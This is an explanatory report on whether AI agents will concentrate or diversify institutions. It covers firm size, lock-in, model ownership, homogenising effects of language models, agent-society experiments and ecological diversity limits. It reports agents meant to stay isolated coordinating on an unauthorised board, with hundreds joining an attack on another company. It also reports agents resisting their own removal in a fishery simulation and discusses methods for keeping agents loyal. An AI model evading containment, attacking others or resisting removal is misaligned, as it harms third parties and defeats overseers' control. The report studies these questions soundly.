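This formula does not include competence. In the fuller model, greater competence can even make firms smaller, since a manager with better agents needs fewer of them. Imas and colleagues therefore describe a possible path in which firms first shrink, then a giant AI firm suddenly replaces them, and then that firm shrinks too as it needs fewer agents to supply the whole market. They call these scenarios rather than forecasts.

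Imas and colleagues think copies of one model could eventually coordinate far better than people, because they can hand over a whole body of work without summarising it. So far the evidence is mostly discouraging. Imas and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which systems of several agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and other research in which adding agents reduced performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. Newer models may do better, but they also report that researchers at OpenAI still find it hard to train agents to divide work productively.

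Agents can coordinate well without being controlled from above. In July 2026, OpenAI tested about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. The agents worked together on a large scale, but hardly in the way their superiors intended, so *a* was low in Williamson's terms.

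The need for human decisions could also continue to limit the size of organisations. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) models a firm in which AI does the routine part of a manager's work but some important decisions still need a person. If those decisions take at least 2% of a manager's time for each subordinate, no manager can have more than 50 subordinates, however good the AI becomes. A firm could still grow by adding levels of management, and the limit would disappear if the firm let agents make those decisions too.

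Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further and argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable if *a* is even slightly below 1. In their simulation, a boss with poor information asks poor questions, gets poor answers and then asks worse questions. Control collapsed in eight of ten runs within 100 rounds of decisions, and in the other two when they ran the simulation for longer.

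This result depends heavily on the assumption that the quality of the answers falls more than in proportion to the quality of the questions. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn justified this with experiments on human memory. When the quality of the answers fell only in proportion, control never collapsed. AI agents need not rely on memory, because each one could read the leader's original instructions. Reports travelling upwards are a harder problem, because a leader cannot read a billion of them and every summary leaves something out.

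### Institutions that never lose power

Even very powerful institutions have eventually changed or fallen. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could bring about lock-in, where an institution or a set of values becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. If AI could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, they argue, people could use it to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely it is.

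Such an institution would have to preserve its goal. Written laws do this poorly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. An AI system that understood the founders' wishes in detail could answer such questions, and the institution could store copies of it around the world. Computers can repair random damage by comparing copies and keeping the majority version. If each copy of a piece of data independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%.

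The agents that act for the institution would also have to stay loyal, although what they learn at work might change their goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest resetting agents often to a tested state and having fresh copies supervise experienced ones. For an important decision, the institution could start many copies of the original system, explain the facts to each in a different order and let them vote. If agents kept turning against the institution's goal after considering a particular argument, a very cautious institution could forbid anyone to study that argument, or even halt technological progress.

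The institution would then have to survive its enemies. This part of the argument assumes that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Governments have fallen because of invasions, succession crises, new technologies and rebellions. A world government would have no foreign states to fear, and AI systems do not age. If loyal agents did all the essential work, including soldiering and policing, a strike or mutiny could not bring it down. It could also afford to have an agent watch every person. In 2022, renting computing power that probably matched or exceeded that of a human brain cost only about $10 an hour.

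The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making body at the top that can prevent any challenge to itself. Lock-in can also happen without a singleton. If independent groups settled space in different directions until no government could ever unite them, their division would be locked in.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the steps about memory and enemies solid, but are less sure about loyalty. Voting among copies removes only the errors that differ from one copy to another, so a thousand copies with a shared flaw could all vote for the same wrong answer. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent are likely to make the same mistakes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise this and also propose testing agents and inspecting their internal reasoning, but these methods would have to work much better than they do now. Their main uncertainty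 about enemies is cybersecurity, since one hack might do more damage if power is centralised.

The argument's largest gap is how any institution would become dominant in the first place. Even if every step is right, it shows only that a dominant institution could stay dominant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman themselves think getting powerful parties to agree would be a much bigger obstacle than the expense. A state that expected its rivals to control a permanent world authority would have a very strong reason to stay out. AI might make agreement easier, because states could jointly design agents to enforce a compromise, but each state would have to trust the design.

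Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also point out that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance of this happening within a thousand years is 63%. If that yearly chance instead halved every century as people learned to prevent lock-in, the total chance would never exceed about 18%.

### Ownership of models and computing

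Even if most organisations stayed small, they might all depend on the same few suppliers. When the White House and leading American AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls in September 2026, NDTV Profit listed six companies: the chipmaker Nvidia and five model developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Xiaomi, also build capable models. The number of developers at or near the frontier is therefore probably closer to ten than a hundred.

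Capital spending is at least as concentrated. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77% more than the year before. Few other companies could spend on that scale, though not all of the money is for AI.

A few AI developers could make institutions more alike without owning any of them. If many courts used the same AI system to draft rulings, its developer could change how all of them interpret contracts. An electricity company, by contrast, has no say in the rulings of the courts it supplies. The AI developer could also refuse to supply institutions it disliked.

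Open-weight models are the most direct answer to this argument. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify a copy that the developer cannot switch off. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index, a comparison of AI models by the company Artificial Analysis, with a score of 58. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE. The top score on the index had risen from 53 to 58 in three weeks, so a gap of about 12 points may amount to months of progress rather than years. However, scores rise in jumps, and there is no fixed way to convert points into time.

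Whether a short lag matters depends on the job. The fishmongers could probably settle their disputes with a model a few months out of date, but a bank defending itself against attackers who have the newest models might not be able to wait. Open models also depend on some well-funded developer choosing to publish them, and running them at scale still takes a lot of computing.

Governments have a further reason to avoid relying on a few foreign suppliers, because a state that ran its courts, taxes and army on another country's models could lose access to them in a dispute or find that somebody had secretly altered them. Large states may therefore pay for their own models even when foreign ones are better, and smaller states could adapt open models. This makes a single worldwide supplier less likely, but it could increase concentration inside each country if a government required all its agencies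 to use one national system. The world might then have ten competing systems, with most people dealing with only one.

Competition law offers limited protection. Authorities can block mergers and punish companies that abuse a dominant position. But American and European law generally allow a company to become dominant by offering a better or cheaper product, and a firm that copied improvements would grow this way. A government may also be reluctant to break up a company it considers important to national security.

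AI agents could also make collusion harder to prosecute. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and similar evidence from German petrol stations. The many firms in a market could then behave much like one, with no explicit agreement for a court to examine. Hadfield and Koh add that a developer might sell agents with this ability to all the competitors in a market.

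### Variety under one authority

Even if these objections failed and one authority came to rule the world, people might still live under many kinds of institutions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution might only need to stop others from acquiring extremely destructive weapons and from escaping into space. If its agents were truly loyal, it would have little reason to censor ideas, because the rest of the population could not threaten it. It could let people vote to change the system, and its fixed goal might even be to protect individual freedom. Such an authority could leave each town to settle disputes by jury, arbitration or drawing lots.

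Concentration of power and uniformity of institutions can therefore each occur without the other. The table compares two imaginary worlds. In one, a single authority permits 100 equally common kinds of court. In the other, 100 independent states of equal size have all adopted the same kind of court.

| | Effective number of top authorities | Effective number of kinds of court |
|---|---|---|
| One authority, varied courts | 1 | 100 |
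| Independent states, identical courts | 100 | 1 |

The arguments about copying, control and permanence mostly concern the first column. A giant firm or a world government could contain either many kinds of institution or very few. The argument about ownership applies to both columns, because one supplier can provide the same model to otherwise independent institutions.

A single authority would still rule out some kinds of institution. Nobody could found a rival army or a fully sovereign state, and if the authority relied on limited AI for its own safety, it might ban institutions that used more capable AI. But it could also protect variety that would otherwise disappear, for example by stopping a powerful group from imposing its marriage law on its neighbours.

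The effective number also doesn't capture how insecure variety is when it depends on a single authority's permission. Suppose that every year there is a 1% chance that the authority permanently abolishes all but one of the 100 kinds of court. After a century, there is a 63% chance that only one kind is left. Now suppose that each kind belongs to a different independent state, which has its own 1% yearly chance of giving it up. On average, about 37 of the 100 kinds survive the century, and there is almost no chance that fewer than ten do.

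## Could institutions become more alike even as their number grows?

Institutions can become alike even when no single authority controls them. Suppose 10,000 trades each set up a disputes scheme like the fishmongers' and ask an AI system to draft the rules. If nearly all of them receive and adopt the same draft, there will be 10,000 more institutions but only one or two more kinds.

DiMaggio and Powell attributed similarity among organisations, which they called isomorphism, to coercive, mimetic and normative pressures. AI models shared by many organisations could strengthen or weaken each of these pressures.

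### Three pressures towards likeness

Coercive pressure comes from governments and other bodies that an organisation depends on. A state may require every company to publish its accounts in the same format, and a corporation may impose its own procedures on its subsidiaries. AI would probably make such demands easier to enforce, because a regulator with cheap agents could examine every small firm instead of a sample. The developer of a widely used model could also exert this pressure by refusing to help with certain arrangements. But agents could make it easier to be unusual, too. A cooperative with an odd system of shares could keep it and have an agent translate its records into the format that the tax office requires.

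Mimetic pressure is strongest when people do not know what will work and so copy an organisation that others respect. A struggling regional university, for example, may hire a star professor to look more like a famous university. A founder who asks a language model for advice may be copying without realising it, because the model's answer reflects whatever was common in the text it learned from. But a model can also describe forms of organisation that the founder has never heard of, or help to test which rules suit the members, and this information should reduce imitation if imitation results from uncertainty.

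Normative pressure comes from the professions. Accountants with similar training tend to approach problems in the same way, and they carry the same ideas from one employer to the next. An organisation that replaces its accountants with AI might be freer to do things differently, because it no longer has to hire from that profession. However, the models learned accounting largely from what accountants wrote. If most organisations use copies of a few models, the systems doing their work will have more in common than graduates of the same school do.

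Mimetic pressure seems the most likely of the three to grow, because asking an AI for a standard answer takes less effort than asking for an unusual one and checking whether it works.

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many organisations rely on the same algorithm or model. The best-known danger is that they all make the same mistakes. Suppose ten banks each wrongly reject 5% of good loan applicants. The chance that all ten reject a particular good applicant is about one in ten trillion if they use different models with independent errors, but 5% if they all use the same model.

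The ten banks could still be very different institutions. One might belong to its customers, another to the state and a third to shareholders. Monoculture would make their decisions alike while leaving their ownership and rules as varied as before.

### Does AI make people's work more alike?

In one of the best-known early studies, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked participants to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories resembled one another more. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the model, even though the collection became less varied.

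*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence from outside the laboratory that writing style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers, and that AI-written college essays vary less and sound more like those of affluent applicants. They argue that language models favour common phrases over rare ones because they predict the next word, and that people who use the models then pick up the same patterns. Most of this evidence concerns style, and a trend across a whole website could have other causes.

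Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of the models themselves in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, such as for a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request. Their main analysis covers 25 models. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated a similarity score for pairs of answers, with a maximum of 1.

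A single model's answers to the same request were very repetitive. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among its 50 answers was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gave the same nine-word motto.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how high answers with different ideas would score. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they describe this as a guide to the scale, not a matched comparison. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river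 and another that compares it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8.

Much of the apparent likeness therefore comes from the answers being about the same thing. This does not explain all of it, since the pairs in the original study passed 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, but they do not claim to have shown that models are diverse.

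Their own test of metaphors for time shows strong concentration. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river. Among the answers that offered only one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors at order 1 was 1.86, slightly less diverse than an even split between two metaphors.

People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may simply reflect human habits. To find out whether the models narrow the range of answers, researchers would need human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the "human" answers they paid for.

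They also tested whether different instructions would make the answers more varied. When they asked for the voice of a poet who avoids clichés, or told the model to avoid the most predictable metaphor, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Users can apparently make the most common idea less dominant by asking, but it is less clear that they get many more ideas.

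Results are quite different for long tasks with many decisions. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times with no memory of earlier attempts. The comparison group was a random sample of 20 human teams.

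| | Statistical models in total | Share finding no clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 human teams | 342 | 58.5% |
| Claude Code, 20 runs | 1,058 | 76.8% |
| Codex, 20 runs | 359 | 60.8% |

Alizadeh and colleagues found that Codex used about as wide a variety of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code used a wider one. No statistical model from either agent was identical to a human one, but the agents' estimates were close to the human ones on most measures. Some of Claude Code's lead reflects the number of models it tried, and many of these may have differed only slightly. Codex used the same basic statistical technique in 95% of its runs. Still, copies of the same agent clearly did not all work the same way.

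The agents' conclusions were much easier to influence than their calculations. Prompting Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis raised the share of runs that declared it supported from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. If a government gave the same instruction to the agents in all its agencies, they would probably reach similar conclusions even if their methods varied.

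Designing an institution is probably closer to this task than to writing a metaphor. Even the fishmongers have to decide who will hear cases, how long a hearing may last, whether the loser can appeal and who pays. Copies of one model could easily differ on these details and might still choose the same overall form, much as the agents used different methods but mostly reached the same answer.

Institutions that become more alike in one way could also become more varied in another. *The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025) argues that AI first reduces variety, but that the resulting standard forms are easier to combine across fields. For example, a builders' arbitration scheme could borrow a hospital's appeals procedure if both used the same format. Ghafouri expects novelty to recover only if people select and combine what AI produces instead of just accepting it. This prediction is theoretical,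 and the short story experiment suggests why novelty may not recover, since individual writers did well without thinking about the collection as a whole.

### From similar text to similar institutions

None of these experiments measured institutions, and written rules are only part of an institution. Two countries can have almost the same constitution while only one has courts that dare to apply it. Schemes with very different written descriptions could also work in the same way.

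Similar text would therefore lead to similar institutions only if groups adopted the model's suggestions as their working rules, and if their different laws, members and circumstances then had little effect on those rules. This is plausible for a small club that wants a constitution quickly, but less so for a fishing port whose members will lose money every week if the rules are wrong.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose a model suggests the same form to 80% of a very large number of new groups. Some of these groups keep the suggestion, and all other groups spread evenly over 100 other forms.

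| Share of advised groups that keep the suggestion | Share of all groups with the common form | Effective number of forms (order 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 40% | 6.1 |
| 25% | 20% | 21.6 |
| 10% | 8% | 67 |

The model is equally repetitive in every row, but the effective number of forms varies about fortyfold. Studies like that of Jiang and colleagues help to estimate the 80%, but they don't measure how many groups would keep a suggested rule after living under it for a year.

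Similar agents can also behave very differently under different rules. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports simulations that changed the rules of interaction, such as the rules of exchange in a market, while keeping the agents and their payoffs the same. This altered the results about as much as large differences between families of AI models did. Copies of one model could therefore staff a jury court and a council of elders without making the two work alike. Whether institutions stay different then depends partly on who chooses the rules, and on whether agents would choose different ones if people left the choice to them.

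### What do groups of AI agents do when left to interact?

Agents can at least agree on simple conventions without central direction. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had agents play a naming game. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten, and both gain points if the letters match and lose points if they do not. Each agent sees a record of its last five interactions, and its instructions do not mention a wider population.

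Populations of 24 to 200 agents always settled on one shared letter. With three of the four AI models in the study, this took about 15 rounds. A large enough group of agents that strongly promoted a different letter could then convert everyone else.

Each population converged on a single convention, but separate populations could settle on different ones. Some letters won more often than others, even with models whose individual agents had shown no preference at first. This bias reduces the variety between populations. If each of ten letters won in a tenth of 1,000 separate populations, the effective number of conventions at order 2 would be 10. If one letter won in 70% of them and the other nine shared the rest equally, the effective number would be 2. If all the populations then merged, it would presumably fall to 1.

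Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents invented anything. They argue that the experiment's code narrows an agent's options after a success, which makes repetition trivial. They also showed the instructions to a range of models, and most identified a coordination game and the best move after a success, which is to repeat the same choice. The agents may just have been reproducing published research from their training data.

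Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that this strategy would not produce agreement across a population, because different pairs would succeed with different letters and then stick to them. When the researchers asked models whom they were playing against, the models always answered as if they had a single opponent. A memorised script also does not explain why a determined minority could overturn a convention.

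The reply is fairly convincing about how the agents reached agreement. But knowledge from training may matter more for institutional diversity than either side's argument suggests. If agents everywhere were trained on the same texts about how to organise a group, separate groups may reproduce the same arrangements without ever meeting.

The naming game also rewards agents only for making the same choice. This makes it a reasonable model of conventions like which side of the road to drive on, but a poor model of clubs or schools, where people may gain from having different options.

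*Project Sid* (2024), an early large experiment by the company Altera, gave agents more freedom. It placed 30 agents with the same personality and the same goal in a village in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. Within 20 minutes the agents had taken on different roles, such as farmer, miner, guard and blacksmith, and they mostly kept them. When the researchers removed the software that let agents form opinions of one another, the roles became more alike and did not last.

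Different villages also developed different roles. Those with the goal of creating a martial society had scouts and strategists, while artistic ones had curators and collectors. But the researchers had assigned these goals, so the experiment shows that agents can develop different roles to suit different goals, not that they would develop different goals by themselves.

The same is true of the laws in another *Project Sid* experiment. The researchers supplied a 20% tax and a voting system. In one run, after three agents campaigned against the tax, the voters cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell to 9%. *Project Sid* acknowledges that such agents cannot show how democracy or money first arises, because their underlying models have already learned about both.

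In a simulation with 500 agents, towns diverged in some ways and converged in others. Agents in one town talked a lot about the environment, while those in another talked about pranks. Meanwhile, a joke religion that 20 agents had instructions to preach spread from one town to others and was still gaining converts after two hours.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is far larger. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, put its population at about 2.6 million. They found that the average content of each day's posts soon became almost constant, while individual posts remained very different from one another. Agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the other agents they talked with. No lasting leaders emerged, and the agents did not agree on who was influential.

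Other research on Moltbook found more local order. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that most of the network's forums had recognisable patterns of posting, and that agents objected when others broke them. *Form Without Function* (2026) summarises an analysis by Lin and colleagues, which found that more than 150,000 agents had formed communities around subjects such as travel, finance and AI consciousness.

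These findings are compatible if agents with similar instructions gathered in the same forums, because a forum could then have its own style without having changed any of its members. Moltbook offers some evidence of distinct local norms, but little evidence that its groups are converging or developing separate institutions. One of its more elaborate arrangements, a system for trading tokens, was inspired by an existing one on the Bitcoin network.

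The experiment closest to lawmaking, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm 2026), is much smaller. It gave groups of five agents a shared fishery and let them write laws as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority voted for them. When fish were plentiful, 75% of groups with laws lasted all 12 rounds without any member starving, compared with 52.5% of groups without laws, although this difference could be due to chance given the number of comparisons made. When there were too few fish for everyone, laws made no clear difference.

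Of the agents' 2,171 proposals, about 47% limited catches, 30% redistributed resources and 21% removed members from the group. Voting narrowed this range. On Rehm's figures, about two-thirds of the 531 laws that passed were catch limits, and only about 2% removed anyone. The effective number of kinds at order 2 was therefore about 2.9 among the proposals but 1.9 among the laws. The software also limited the possible kinds from the start by restricting what a law could change. These figures combine all the groups, so they do not show whether one group's laws differed from another's.

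The way the software presented a law strongly affected whether agents approved it. In a separate test of a law that removed a member, agents approved it 8% of the time if a preview named the victim at once, and 55% of the time if the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Groups that use the same voting software might therefore pass similar laws even if their members differ.

Whether any of these groups is a society is debatable. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) propose four criteria: agents must have individual objectives that can conflict, live under shared rules, make their own decisions, and interact in large numbers over time. They argue that no existing system meets all four. In the naming game, the agents were too similar and the setting too simple. Moltbook has enough agents, but outsiders cannot tell how far they follow their owners'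 instructions.

*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) makes a related criticism, arguing that cooperation and punishment exist only where somebody could gain by acting against the group, and that AI agents in simulations have nothing at stake. The fishery experiment complicates this claim, because one model behaved as if it had something to lose. It approved its own proposals to remove a member 85% of the time when the member was another agent, but only 3% of the time when the proposal was to remove itself. Such interests were not stable, since one sentence in the instructions could raise the rate at which agents accepted their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

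The argument that institutions will multiply assumes that groups want different things, so an experiment in which every agent has the same objective leaves out the main reason to expect different rules. Convergence in such an experiment is therefore weak evidence about agents that work for fishmongers, tenants and banks with opposing interests. The separate roles in *Project Sid* also do not show that agents with opposing interests would build new kinds of institution.

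### Could AI hollow institutions out?

Some critics think AI will damage institutions more than standardise them. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI is likely to destroy civic institutions such as universities, the free press and the rule of law. They say that these institutions depend on people who work together, take intellectual risks and challenge one another within a structure of roles and rules, and that AI erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people.

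If AI drafts every judgment, young lawyers may never learn to write one, and in thirty years few people will be able to tell whether a draft is good. If a town council relies on an AI summary and votes without debate, its members may never hear the strongest objection.

One reply is that such effects depend on how people design and use the technology. A court could require its judges to write their own reasons before seeing an AI draft. Hebrew University's *How AI Might Be Narrowing Our Worldview* (2025) describes law professor Michal Shur-Ofry's proposal for addressing a related problem, that AI gives everybody the same mainstream answers. She wants developers to build systems that alert users to other possible answers, and regulators to support a variety of systems so that people can easily get a second opinion.

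The reply shows that destruction is not inevitable, but the proposed remedies may be weak. One is a setting that makes a model's answers more random, but Sourati and colleagues cite research in which this was not enough to restore lost variety. A second model's opinion is also less useful if the two models are similar. The larger difficulty is that careful use takes time. A court with a long backlog has a strong reason to let judges sign a model's drafts, even if everybody agrees that they should write their own.

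Accountability may be especially hard to preserve. The study by Alizadeh and colleagues suggests that someone who controls an agency's prompts could change its conclusions while its calculations still looked sound. An outsider who checked only the calculations would miss this.

If Hartzog and Silbey are right, the usual measures of diversity could miss the loss. A country might keep its jury courts, religious courts and commercial tribunals, each handling the same share of cases as before. The effective number of kinds would not change, even if the people in all of them had stopped deciding anything and merely approved what the same model had written.

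## How do energy, materials and numbers limit the diversity of living things?

Even if cheap AI agents made institutions easy to found, energy, materials and numbers might still limit how many kinds of institution could last. Ecologists have studied such limits in plants and animals for well over a century, and some writers apply their results to human society, with disputed success. The ecological results seem to conflict. Large, warm, wet places usually have more species than small, cold or dry ones, but fertilising a meadow often reduces the number of species in it.

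### Area

A large island usually has more species than a small one. Ecologists describe the relation with the formula

S = cA^z

where S is the number of species, A is the area, c is the number of species on one unit of area, and the exponent z sets how quickly species increase with area. Many use z = 0.25, a value that goes back to work by the ecologist Frank Preston in 1962. An island ten times as large as another should then have 10^0.25, or about 1.8, times as many species. The results depend heavily on z:

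| z | Species on an island ten times as large | Area needed for twice as many species |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.4 times as many | about 100 times as large |
| 0.25 | 1.8 times as many | 16 times as large |
| 0.35 | 2.2 times as many | about 7 times as large |
| 1 | 10 times as many | twice as large |

*The island species–area relationship* (Triantis, Guilhaumon and Whittaker, 2012) compared 20 formulas on 601 sets of island data. The formula above ranked first, and the number of species usually kept rising with area instead of levelling off. *On the form of species–area relationships in habitat islands and true islands* (Matthews, Guilhaumon and colleagues, 2016) repeated the comparison on 207 sets of "habitat islands", such as woods surrounded by farmland. The same formula ranked first again, although it gave the best fit in only 24% of the sets for which any formula worked. The average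 z was lower than on true islands, and the paper warns against assuming that z is always 0.25. *Landscape, Human Disturbance, and Climate Factors Drive the Species Richness* reports a z of 0.24 for invasive herbs but only 0.15 for invasive shrubs on 53 islands in Fujian, China.

Some species–area curves rise because of how people count. Matthews, Triantis and Whittaker explain in *The Species–Area Relationship* that when a researcher keeps adding new ground to a survey, the total can never fall, because species already on the list stay there. When researchers count each island separately, a larger island sometimes has fewer species than a smaller one, so the fact that larger islands generally have more species needs another explanation.

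Larger islands tend to have more species for several reasons. They tend to contain more kinds of habitat, and more seeds and birds happen to land on them. They also hold larger populations. An island with ten pairs of finches could lose them all in one bad winter, while an island with 10,000 pairs would probably keep some.

### Energy and the number of individuals

In 1983 the ecologist David Wright proposed that area matters largely because a larger island collects more energy. He replaced area in the formula with total available energy, E, which is area multiplied by plant growth per square kilometre. This gives S = kE^z, where k is a constant. A lush island could then have as many species as a much larger barren one. Kalmar and Currie (2006), in *A global model of island biogeography*, report that total plant growth accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the number of land and freshwater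 bird species on Wright's 28 islands.

Almost all of those islands were on continental shelves, so they provided little evidence about the effect of distance from the mainland. Kalmar and Currie examined 346 islands, from tropical atolls to frozen islands near Antarctica, and found that area, climate and isolation mattered about equally. Together, such factors explained 85–90% of the variation in the number of bird species.

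Their results also conflict with the simplest version of Wright's formula, in which a tenfold increase in area multiplies the number of species by the same factor in any climate. On the coldest islands, area made almost no difference. At an average temperature of 30°C, z was 0.44, so an island ten times as large had about 2.8 times as many species. Area, warmth and rain each seemed to set an upper limit on the number of species, so an island short of any one could have few species however much it had of the other two.

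Wright argued that more energy supports more individuals, that larger populations are less likely to die out, and that more species therefore survive. Ecologists call this the more-individuals hypothesis. *The more-individuals hypothesis revisited* (Storch, Bohdalková and Okie, 2018) traces the idea back to Darwin, who argued that an area can support only so much life. If very many species share the area, most must be rare, and a run of bad seasons could wipe out a rare species.

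A simplified model shows how the chain works. Suppose a region has J individuals and S species, so the average population is J/S. If each individual needs an amount of energy B, then J cannot exceed E/B. Suppose also that each species' yearly chance of extinction is inversely proportional to the average population, which makes it aS/J for some constant a, and that each species gives rise to v new ones per year on average. The number of species stops changing when gains equal losses:

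v = aS/J, so S = vJ/a

If a/v is 10,000, for example, a region with a million birds has 100 species and a region with two million has 200, so the average population per species is 10,000 in both. Extra energy first makes populations larger and extinctions rarer. New species then accumulate until the average population returns to its original size. Storch and colleagues also derive that the number of species is proportional to the number of individuals from a fuller model in which some species are common and others rare.

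### Is the number of individuals really what matters?

In small experiments, the chain often seems to hold. Researchers have added food to water-filled tree holes and to the floor of a Costa Rican rainforest, and in such studies they often find more individuals and more species of insects and other small animals. Storch and colleagues find this unsurprising, since extra food attracts animals from nearby. The result does not show that the number of individuals explains why Peru has more species than Finland.

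Evidence from larger areas is mixed. Places with more birds or ants generally have more species of them, but the link is much weaker for butterflies, lizards and trees. Fewer than half of the studies that Storch and colleagues reviewed supported the hypothesis.

If energy affects the number of species only through the number of individuals, it should predict the number of individuals better than it predicts the number of species. Researchers usually find the opposite. In forest plots around the world, warmer plots have many more tree species but only somewhat more trees. A sample of 100 trees from a warmer plot also contains more species than a sample of 100 from a cooler one, so the larger number of trees cannot be the whole reason.

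The forest result is weaker than it looks because each plot covers only a tenth of a hectare. A tree species that disappears from a plot is not necessarily extinct, since seeds can arrive from the surrounding forest. The relevant number is how many trees the species has across its whole range, which is much harder to count.

An increase in the number of species can also increase the number of individuals. A bird species that eats insects under tree bark uses food that other birds cannot reach, so its arrival can raise the total number of birds. *Climate reverses directionality in the richness–abundance relationship* (2020) tested this explanation against the reverse, that more individuals lead to more species, in 23 forest regions. The data favoured the first explanation in eight regions and the second in six, and could not distinguish between them in the other nine.

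A more recent test used unusually careful measurements of plant growth in the rainforests between the Andes and the Amazon. *Net primary productivity but not its remote‐sensing proxies predict mammal diversity* (2025) reports that places with more plant growth had more mammals and more mammal species. But the results contradicted the prediction that plant growth would be more closely related to the number of individual mammals than to the number of species.

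Storch and colleagues conclude that differences in the number of individuals cannot, in general, be the only reason places with more energy have more species. They could not reject the weaker claim that the number of individuals helps limit diversity. Other causes probably matter too, such as warmth, which may speed up the formation of new species, and a stable climate, which makes extinctions less likely.

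### What happens to a fertilised meadow?

Fertiliser should make a meadow more diverse if more energy and materials always support more species. The oldest test of this prediction is Park Grass, a hay meadow at Rothamsted in Hertfordshire, where John Lawes and Henry Gilbert began an experiment in 1856 to measure how fertiliser affected yields. *Stomatal conductance limited the CO2 response of grassland in the last century* describes the experiment as covering about 2.8 hectares, with 20 main plots that receive different fertilisers. Some plots receive nitrogen, phosphorus or potassium alone, and others receive them in combination. Workers cut the hay every June.

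*The landscape model* reports that the mix of species in the previously uniform meadow changed dramatically within three years. According to *The importance of long‐term experiments in agriculture*, the site soon looked more like a trial of seed mixtures than of fertilisers, and regular plant surveys began.

Adding nitrogen reduced the number of species, and stopping let many return. In 1989, after more than 130 years, Rothamsted stopped adding nitrogen to some of the meadow's plots. *The electronic Rothamsted Archive (e-RA)* reports that some of these are now as diverse as plots that never received any. Diversity also rose elsewhere in the meadow as cleaner air deposited less nitrogen, so the end of fertilising may not explain all of the recovery. The recovery probably also depended on seeds from neighbouring plots, some only metres away.

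Park Grass has two weaknesses. First, some nitrogen fertilisers make soil acidic, which can kill plants for reasons unrelated to competition. *Genome size and ploidy influence angiosperm species' biomass* reports that the unlimed soil ranges from pH 3.6 to 5.7, depending on the nitrogen treatment. Comparisons with the limed parts of the plots help to separate the effects of acidity from those of competition. Second, Lawes and Gilbert did not repeat each treatment on enough plots, so researchers could mistake the effect of an unusual patch of ground for the effect of a treatment. *An African grassland responds similarly to long-term fertilization* reduces this concern by reporting similar results from a separate long-term experiment on another continent.

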